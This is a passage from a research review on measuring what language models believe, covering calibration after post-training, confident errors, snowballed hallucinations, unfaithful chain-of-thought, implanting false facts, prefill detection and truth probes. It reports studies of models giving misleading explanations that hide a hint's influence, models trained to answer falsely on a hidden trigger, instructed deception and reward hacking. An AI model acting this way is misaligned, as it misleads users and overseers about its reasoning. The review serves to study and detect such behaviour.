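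OpenAI's GPT-4 report also described how training on human feedback affected calibration. Developers have since stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. Current evidence therefore comes mostly from open models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of post-training and the chat template. They computed the ECE from the probabilities of all four answer letters on MMLU questions.

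| Model | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.13 and the template added another 0.03. Accuracy improved at both steps, but the chat models overestimated their accuracy by a wider margin.

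Chat training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and chat models on assigning users' requests to categories. The chat model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three, including Qwen2.5 7B, whose ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. The confidence measure was only approximate.

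### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, so it isn't surprising that next-token training calibrates the model. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, then across the questions where the largest group contains 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time.

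Their explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model would lose. Suppose that on certain questions a base model gives its favourite answer 70% of the probability, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between this answer and all others is

−(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Scaling the favourite answer's probability down to 60%, across all its wordings, would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rescaling would lower its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn, but they have only partial proofs of this assumption.

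The model also has to make the adjustment token by token, starting with the first, so it must predict what it will answer, though not whether the answer is right. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France but not when it requires a long calculation, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons before answering.

The results of more than 650 experiments mostly fit these predictions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. When they reasoned through maths problems first, they became underconfident. On school arithmetic, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

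Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. This difference is consistent with the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to give the actual text a high probability, whereas preference training rewards it for widening the gap in probability between a preferred reply and a rejected one.

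Results for Olmo 2 7B suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes more of the distortion. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.163 on trivia questions after that stage, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. But they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a single answer. Fine-tuning can raise that average by making the wording more predictable, without making the model more confident in the meaning. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, although they also used different models.

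### The same answer from a different speaker

Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed chat models a question with an answer in either the assistant's earlier message or the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers chose the assistant's supposed answers, and most were wrong because they tested all four options for each question.

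The table shows how much more confidence, in percentage points, the models gave an answer when it appeared as their own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one option can be correct, so the confidences for the four options should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135 and 243% when the user gave the answers, and between 198 and 315% when the assistant did. Confidence was also higher for the assistant's answers in arithmetic problems and in TruthfulQA. Sycophancy would have produced more confidence in the user's answers.

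Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own messages because it would not have written an answer it found unlikely. That inference would be reasonable if the model had written the answer, but in this experiment it hadn't. Which message the answer appeared in carried no information about the question, so the extra confidence is poor evidence of a firmer belief. The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of the speaker, because the prompts for stated confidence asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

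Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the average ECE for the probability of "true" from 0.29 to 0.19, which closed about half of the gap with the base models' 0.10. Stated percentages had the highest error of the three measures in these open models, even with the answer in the user's message. In contrast, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

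### Confident errors

An average can hide confident errors, which matter most to someone who relies on confidence to detect mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
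|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The exact figures are unreliable. Elsewhere the same paper reports 92 and 924 confident errors for Qwen3 8B, and its results conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. But confident errors rose about tenfold or more in every pair in both sets of counts, so the direction of the effect is clear.

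Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' parameters, because it persisted when they removed the chat template. Their results support a weaker claim, since removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral, from 924 to 378 for Qwen and from 637 to 108 for Llama, compared with 63, 92 and 18 for the base models. This comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompt included two sample questions with short answers and the chat models' plain prompt had none. The template mattered much less in the multiple-choice tests, perhaps because a single letter leaves no room for differences in wording.

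Repeated sampling didn't expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that chat models had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors came back with the same false name. Variation between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in chat models, which is close to guessing. This weakens the test Shanahan and colleagues proposed, which treats varying answers as a sign that a model is making things up, because a chat model can make up an answer and then repeat it.

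These errors don't appear to conceal a correct answer. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the right name's token ranked first in fewer than 4% of the confident errors and below 50th in more than a third. Classifiers trained on the network's intermediate activations also showed no sign that it had retained the right name. High confidence in a false answer is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a false belief, and even weaker evidence that it is lying.

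### The base model as a reference

If the base model is better calibrated, a researcher can use it to correct the chat version's confidence. Tan and colleagues had chat models answer questions, then measured confidence in each answer by the average probability the base model assigned to its tokens. On trivia questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ECEs were still 0.25 and 0.32. The base model's probabilities are therefore a better measure of confidence than the chat model's own, but they can still be poorly calibrated.

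Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the chat model's final activations to the base model's, without using the correct answers. Confidence computed from the mapped activations was nearly as well calibrated as the base model's own. They conclude that post-training does not entirely erase the information needed for calibration. The result shows that researchers can recover this information from the chat model's activations, but not that the chat model uses it.

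Cases where the two models give different answers are harder. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical pair disagreed on 29% of medical exam questions and 47% of maths problems. Suppose the chat model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.40. Even an infinite temperature would only bring the chat model down to 0.50, because temperature can't reverse its preference. Fitting a temperature to many such cases makes the chat model underconfident. An earlier method, DACA, avoids this by using only the questions on which the models agree.

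Luo and colleagues instead use every question, but give a disagreement more weight if the base model and other base models also gave the chat model's answer a fairly high probability. This lowered the average ECE compared with DACA, from 0.067 to 0.051 on the medical questions and from 0.078 to 0.057 on the maths problems. Disagreements therefore contain usable information, but the weights matter. In a separate test that gave disagreements full weight, adding about half of them worked better than adding them all.

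Using the base model as a reference assumes that post-training changed the model's confidence but not its knowledge. If post-training taught the model a fact, the base model's doubt about that fact is out of date. The base model is also an unreliable reference if it is miscalibrated on the subject. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this for TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions and are unlike typical training text. A base model that is well calibrated on trivia may therefore be a poor reference for the Great Wall claim.

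### A changed belief or a more confident report

Post-training could raise the probability of "No" by changing the model's belief or by making it report the same belief with more confidence. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the first would change z, the degree of belief, and the second would increase β, which sets how strongly responses depend on z.

Several results favour the second reading for at least part of the effect. A single temperature corrected an early chat model's probabilities on several tests, a linear map recovers most of the base model's calibration, and confidence changes with the apparent speaker. But a larger β can't explain why a model switches to a different answer, because making a preference stronger never reverses it. Some switches may have occurred because two answers were nearly tied and a small change reversed their order. Others probably reflect new knowledge or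 a new way of working out the answer.

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared which answers the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. When the final answers agreed, the two versions had stayed close throughout, and the chat version ended up more confident. When the final answers differed, the versions had split abruptly at an intermediate layer. This fits a more confident report of the same answer in the first case and a change in the computation in the second, though a changed computation need not mean a changed belief.

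Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that overconfidence is a failure to report information the model still has. They found the direction in a base model's activations that corresponds to high stated confidence, then shifted the chat version's activations along it. Qwen2.5 7B's average stated confidence, normally 88%, ranged from 39% to 99% depending on the shift. This shows that post-training preserved the mechanism for stating confidence, but not that it preserved the base model's information about when it is likely to be right.

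For a single claim, a researcher can check how much of the change general overconfidence explains. Going from 0.70 to 0.97 multiplies the log-odds of "No" by about four. If a temperature of four also calibrates the chat model on similar questions, general overconfidence explains the whole rise. If the right temperature is two, the corrected probability is 0.85, and the remaining rise from 0.70 suggests that post-training changed either what the model believes about the Wall or how it has learned to answer questions about it. The similar questions should be other popular misconceptions, since a temperature fitted to ordinary trivia may not suit claims that many people get wrong.

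## What does a model reveal when it must justify or defend a claim?

A model's argument for the Great Wall myth contains far more claims than a "Yes" does, and a researcher can compare each one with the model's other outputs. How much the argument reveals about the model's beliefs depends on who chose the claim it defends and whether anyone has challenged that claim.

| Procedure | On the Great Wall | Result that would suggest belief |
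|---|---|---|
| Explain an answer already given | The model answers that the Wall is visible from the Moon, and the user asks why | The model accepts the same reasons when asked about them separately, and its answer changes if the reasons no longer apply |
| Justify a claim written in advance | A prefill opens the reply with "The Wall is visible from the Moon because", and the model continues | Reasons alone suggest very little, since the researcher chose the claim. A model that breaks off to correct it may disbelieve it |
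| Defend a claim under challenge | The user objects that the Wall is only a few metres wide | The model keeps the claim when told to question it, and also uses it in related estimates |

In all three cases, a fluent argument is weak evidence of what the model believes. A model trained on many arguments for the myth about the Wall can reproduce them whether or not it represents the myth as true.

### False claims in support of wrong answers

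Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how ChatGPT and GPT-4 explained their own wrong answers. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for which justifying a wrong answer requires specific false evidence. The sets asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. In the first set, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

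The researchers then asked each model about each of its false supporting claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. GPT-4 had answered only 17% of the original questions correctly, and it rejected most of the evidence it had given for its wrong answers.

Both models began their replies with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. They had to produce that word in a single pass through the network, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that one pass is not enough to test whether a large number is prime or to search for a route. If a model's reply to a question about primality begins with "No", the natural way to continue is with a factorisation, whether or not one exists. The researchers call the resulting false claims snowballed hallucinations.

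The ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently is enough to explain GPT-4's first reply, without any intent to deceive. A liar would believe that 13 is not a factor of 9677 while asserting that it is. The experiment shows only that GPT-4 could work this out when asked, and it may not have done so until the second question. A false justification is therefore equally weak evidence that the model believes it and that the model is lying.

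The recognition rates may be too high, because every claim the researchers checked was false. A model that tends to reject claims would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones, so a fairer test would have included true claims. In some cases, though, the model corrected the claim. GPT-4 had claimed that Senator John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania, and in the new conversation it replied that he had attended Bowdoin College.

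Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors about senators and reduced them to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, in which a mistake in an early step led to others later.

### Snowballing in reasoning models

Later models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to detect a mistake. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and its reasoning version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 2,500 problems. When a model got a problem wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question for the small model. The small model answered this question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with a factual error.

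Errors from missing knowledge were rarer in the reasoning model, but many errors of this kind remained. The 70% figure probably overstates the influence of context, because a model that usually gets a fact right will often correct an occasional slip on a second attempt, whatever the context. Asking the separate question many times would show how much of the effect is chance.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for any wrong answer to a question that the same model, without further training, answers correctly when asked in the same or equivalent wording. It separates these errors from confabulation, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge. This distinction helps researchers study honesty, because only a semantic illusion leaves a correct answer for them to recover.

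A user can also start the process. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), an attacking model asks about something that is not in a picture as if it were there. If the other model accepts this, the attacker asks for explanations and comparisons that depend on it, and the answers tend to follow the conversation more than the picture. The request "Explain why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" also contains a false premise. A model that accepts it might write that the Wall is 50 km wide, and a researcher should ask about that width in a new conversation before concluding that the model believes it.

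More reflection does not reliably lead a model to abandon a false claim. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that reflecting on a false claim could increase a reasoning model's confidence in it. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to accept false facts and then told it to think critically about them. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

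### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can contain only true statements and still misrepresent why a model gave its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading patterns to prompts, for example by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option the pattern pointed to but never mentioned the reordering in their explanations. When that option was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it. The review also describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the network's internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it.

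Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (36%) and to a user's opinion (54%). These figures depend on how acknowledgements are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

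A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it, so the counts do not establish suppression. But they do show that the explanation a user sees is a poor substitute for the reasoning when a researcher wants to know what influenced an answer.

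*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It measured how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. With 16 sampled explanations and a hint attributed to a professor, the rate approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two other models. Researchers should therefore ask for several explanations before concluding that a model never cites a cause. But a user who reads one explanation and takes it to be the whole reason can still be misled.

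Models can give misleading explanations even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and then reversed the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and gave the correct hemispheres as its reason. When the question was reversed, it still answered "No" 126 times out of 200. In one of these replies, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

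Arcuschin and colleagues examined 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful if the model mostly gave the same answer to both questions and that answer matched a wider bias towards "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat model) | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
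| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The base model's result suggests that training to please users is not the only cause. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, only the facts were inconsistent, such as different release dates for the same film. The wording of the question may have led the model to retrieve different facts. That can't explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Reasoning models did much better, but raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its rate of unfaithful pairs. On some questions, it had replied that it lacked the information under the lower limit but invented reasons for a definite answer under the higher one.

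The same check works for the Great Wall. A researcher can ask whether the Wall is wider than the narrowest object visible from the Moon, and then whether that object is wider than the Wall. A model that answers "Yes" to both did not get its answers by comparing the same two widths.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) produced a bias directly by altering a model's activations so that it switched from "No" to "Yes". The question stated that the golfer Mel had finished above Ada and asked whether Ada could have finished first. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered towards "Yes", wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", contradicting the question to support its new answer.

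A strong bias towards one answer can also override correct reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its private reasoning, the model checked the sum and found it correct. Its answer first called the sum incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the network predicts two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and that it is knowledgeable.

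This single transcript shows that a model can deny a fact it has just stated, with no apparent motive to mislead. Haiku then corrected itself, whereas GPT-4 invented support for its claim about 9677. Anyone who saw only Haiku's opening "No" would have concluded that it had got the arithmetic wrong or was lying about it.

Researchers can test whether the reasons in an explanation affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer. If the answer stops changing at some point, the model had probably settled on it before writing the remaining sentences. Those sentences may still describe the model's reasons accurately, so this does not prove the explanation unfaithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead checks explanations with counterfactual experiments, altering the prompt and observing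 the effect. If a model explains that the Great Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon, a researcher can ask about an imaginary wall 200 km wide. If the model still answers "No", it was not relying on the width alone.

### Testing the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they used the most convincing of 20 system prompts that another model had written, or about 40,000 synthetic documents. They also tried mechanistic editing, which changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

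The researchers measured three properties. Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks and in reasoning several steps away. To test this with a false baking temperature, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Robustness means that the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny. Besides the debates with a second model, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact. The third property is how closely the model's internal representation of the fact resembles that of genuine knowledge, which they measured with truth probes.

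| Method | Distant reasoning | Scrutiny | Internal likeness to true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly uses the fact | Often abandons it | High on a standard probe, low on a stricter one |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely uses it | Mostly abandons it | Low |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly uses it | Mostly keeps it | High on a standard probe, and on the stricter one for the most plausible facts |

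The plausibility of the claim mattered as well as the method. Synthetic documents worked well for conceivable events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, and for subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. They worked less well for claims that contradict basic science.

The prompted models are the most informative case for interpreting a justification because they often stopped using the false fact once someone questioned it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the underlying belief had not changed, though the prompt may have changed it temporarily. Either way, using a claim consistently within one conversation does not show that the model believes it elsewhere.

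They also checked whether scrutiny exposes pretence. When they told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the fact, but poorly when they also told it to question its reasoning. This is good evidence that scrutiny can distinguish belief from pretence when the model is known to be pretending. If a claim survives scrutiny, that is less conclusive evidence of belief, because models may have had little training in questioning what they believe. Up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning did not consistently weaken the facts implanted by documents.

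The stricter probe tests whether any direction in the model's activations separates false implanted facts from true statements. Even when the probe finds one, the model may still believe the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of those words instead of disbelief.

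Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make prompts as effective as training documents at implanting false facts. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. Before this training, Qwen3-8B almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with such a fact. They counted a reply as showing belief only if the model used the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such replies rose from 9% without the training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Under repeated objections, however, the new facts held up less well than facts implanted by training on documents about them.

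The researchers also decoded the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model produced many of these terms, but the trained model did not. The researchers then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt in either its reasoning or its answer. This raised its scores on most of the tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Training a model to defend claims without hedging would weaken the same evidence.

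*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) extends the tests to a belief about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. It also checks whether the model rates its own reward hacking more favourably. Training on reward hacking still made the model misaligned more broadly despite the implanted belief, so a model can pass some tests of a belief without that belief shaping what it learns later.

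### Text inserted as the model's own

A prefill works as a test only if the model treats the inserted words as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written the text.

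Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. With more explicit questions and warnings, it detected up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When it only had to continue a conversation, it rarely mentioned that anything was wrong, and most other models never did.

Whether a model noticed inserted text was largely separate from whether it resisted it. When the researchers wrote the start of Opus 4.5's answer, the model disowned the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When they inserted an earlier reply, it returned to its usual choice without disowning the text in 28% of cases. Unfamiliar style made detection more likely in Anthropic's models but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. Some detection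 also relied on unintended features of the test, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added.

Wang and colleagues excluded factual questions, so their rates may not apply to the Great Wall myth. Their results still suggest how to interpret a prefilled justification. If the model breaks off and calls the myth a misconception, this is fair evidence of its usual answer, whether or not it detected the inserted text. If it continues with an argument, it may be completing words that it would attribute to someone else. A researcher can find out by asking the model who wrote the opening, and should repeat the test with an opening in the model's own style.

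### Confidence on instruction

A firm defence may also reflect an instruction to sound firm. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated each of their answers twice on a scale from 0 to 1. Reported belief, b, is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. Commitment, c, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, regardless of whether it is true. The gap between them is

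Γ = c − b.

The researchers told three open models to answer falsely, either plainly, in a way that appeared honest, or with maximum certainty. The table shows the average ratings on MASK for answers that an automated monitor judged deceptive.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B: c, b | GPT-OSS-20B: c, b | GLM-4.7-Flash: c, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a falsehood plainly | 0.35, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.09 |
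| Make it appear honest | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.09 |
| Express maximum certainty | 0.70, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.05 | 0.59, 0.11 |

Commitment rose sharply with the last instruction, while reported belief hardly changed. The rise was partly obedience, since that instruction told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify. The low belief ratings could also have reflected the instruction to answer falsely. To check this, Asad and colleagues showed the answers to the same models in a new conversation without that instruction, and the belief ratings stayed low.

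The gap also appeared when nobody had asked for a falsehood. For Qwen and GLM, average commitment exceeded average belief in the answers that the monitor judged deceptive, while belief exceeded commitment in the other answers. Asking how likely an answer was to be true detected deception better than asking how well the model could defend it, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.72 for Qwen on MASK. However, the researchers collected only ratings and did not test whether a model would hold its position in an actual argument.

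Asad and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name. With that trigger, versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave their false answers high belief ratings, averaging 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues suggest that these models behave as if they believe the answers. The training may instead have taught them to rate whatever they had just answered as true. A researcher could test this by keeping the trigger in the prompt and asking a follow-up question that depends on the disputed fact.

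## Do internal activations carry a truth signal apart from the answer?

Training can change what a model writes, how confident it sounds and how it rates its own answers. A truth probe instead reads the network's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce its next token. If the probe classifies the Great Wall myth as false while the model affirms it, the model seems to have information that its answer doesn't reflect. Researchers have found cases that look like this, but showing that a probe is accurate is easier than showing what it measures.

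### How a truth probe works

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where Llama 2 represents the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They gave it two statements labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one that placed Chicago in Canada. They replaced the network's activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, pushed the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so those activations seemed to hold information about the whole statement.

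To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many statements whose truth is known and records the activations at the full stop in one layer. For each statement this gives x, a list of several thousand numbers. The researcher subtracts the overall average from every list, then averages the true statements (μ₊) and the false ones (μ₋) separately. The difference is the truth direction,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

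and the probe's score for a new statement is

p(true) = σ(θ · x).

Here θ · x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts that sum to a value between 0 and 1. If x had only two numbers, with θ = (2, 0.4) and x = (−0.6, 0.5) for the Great Wall myth, then θ · x would be −1.2 + 0.2 = −1, and the score, σ(−1), would be about 0.27.

Many studies instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate true from false training statements. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but shifting activations along the difference of averages did more to make the model treat false statements as true.

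A probe trained on city statements could be detecting likely sentences rather than true ones, since truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.85 in that set. Inserting "not" reversed the correlation to −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe trained on statements together with their negations would therefore do poorly if it tracked only likelihood. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both.

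Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason next-token training would produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer network on artificial text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. This resembles inferring an author from an opening paragraph, and suggests that a truth direction could partly represent how reliable the current text is.

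### Probes without labels

Labels limit the training statements to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They completed each question with both "Yes" and "No" and recorded the activations, x⁺ and x⁻. They subtracted each group's average, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not separate the groups by themselves, and searched for a probe p that minimised

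[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises a probe if its scores for the two answers don't add up to 1. The second stops it from scoring everything 0.5. Averaged over five models, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can carry a correct answer when the output is wrong, but it comes from one model, since most of the others were not misled.

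Consistency is also a weak constraint. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that for any probe found this way, there is an arbitrary probe that scores equally well on the formula. In practice, such a search tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations, which may not be truth.

### Why probes outperform answers

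When a probe is right and a model's answer is wrong, one possible explanation is that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared a probe on the final layer with a query, meaning the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The table shows the accuracy of the probe, the query and a weighted average of the two for GPT-J.

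| Questions | Query | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no search queries | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science exams | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement. In "confabulation", the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe gives an uncertain score. In "deception", both give high-confidence results and only the probe is right. They took this term from earlier work and do not mean that the model intends to mislead. In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some kinds of question and the query on others. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 on the Great Wall question, a probe score of 0.45 for the myth would suggest confabulation, and a score of 0.03 would count as deception.

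Most disagreements between the probe and the query occurred when at least one of them had low confidence. Only CREAK produced many cases of deception, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. The query's accuracy there was close to chance, so the prompt may have been the problem, and the researchers expect that a better prompt would change the results.

Better calibration explains much of the probes' advantage. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 100 obscure questions with a probability of 0.95 each, and the right answer is "No" for 55 of them. A probe that assigns "No" a probability of 0.55 every time gets 55 right, ten more than the model, without any information about which answers are "No". GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its queries were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

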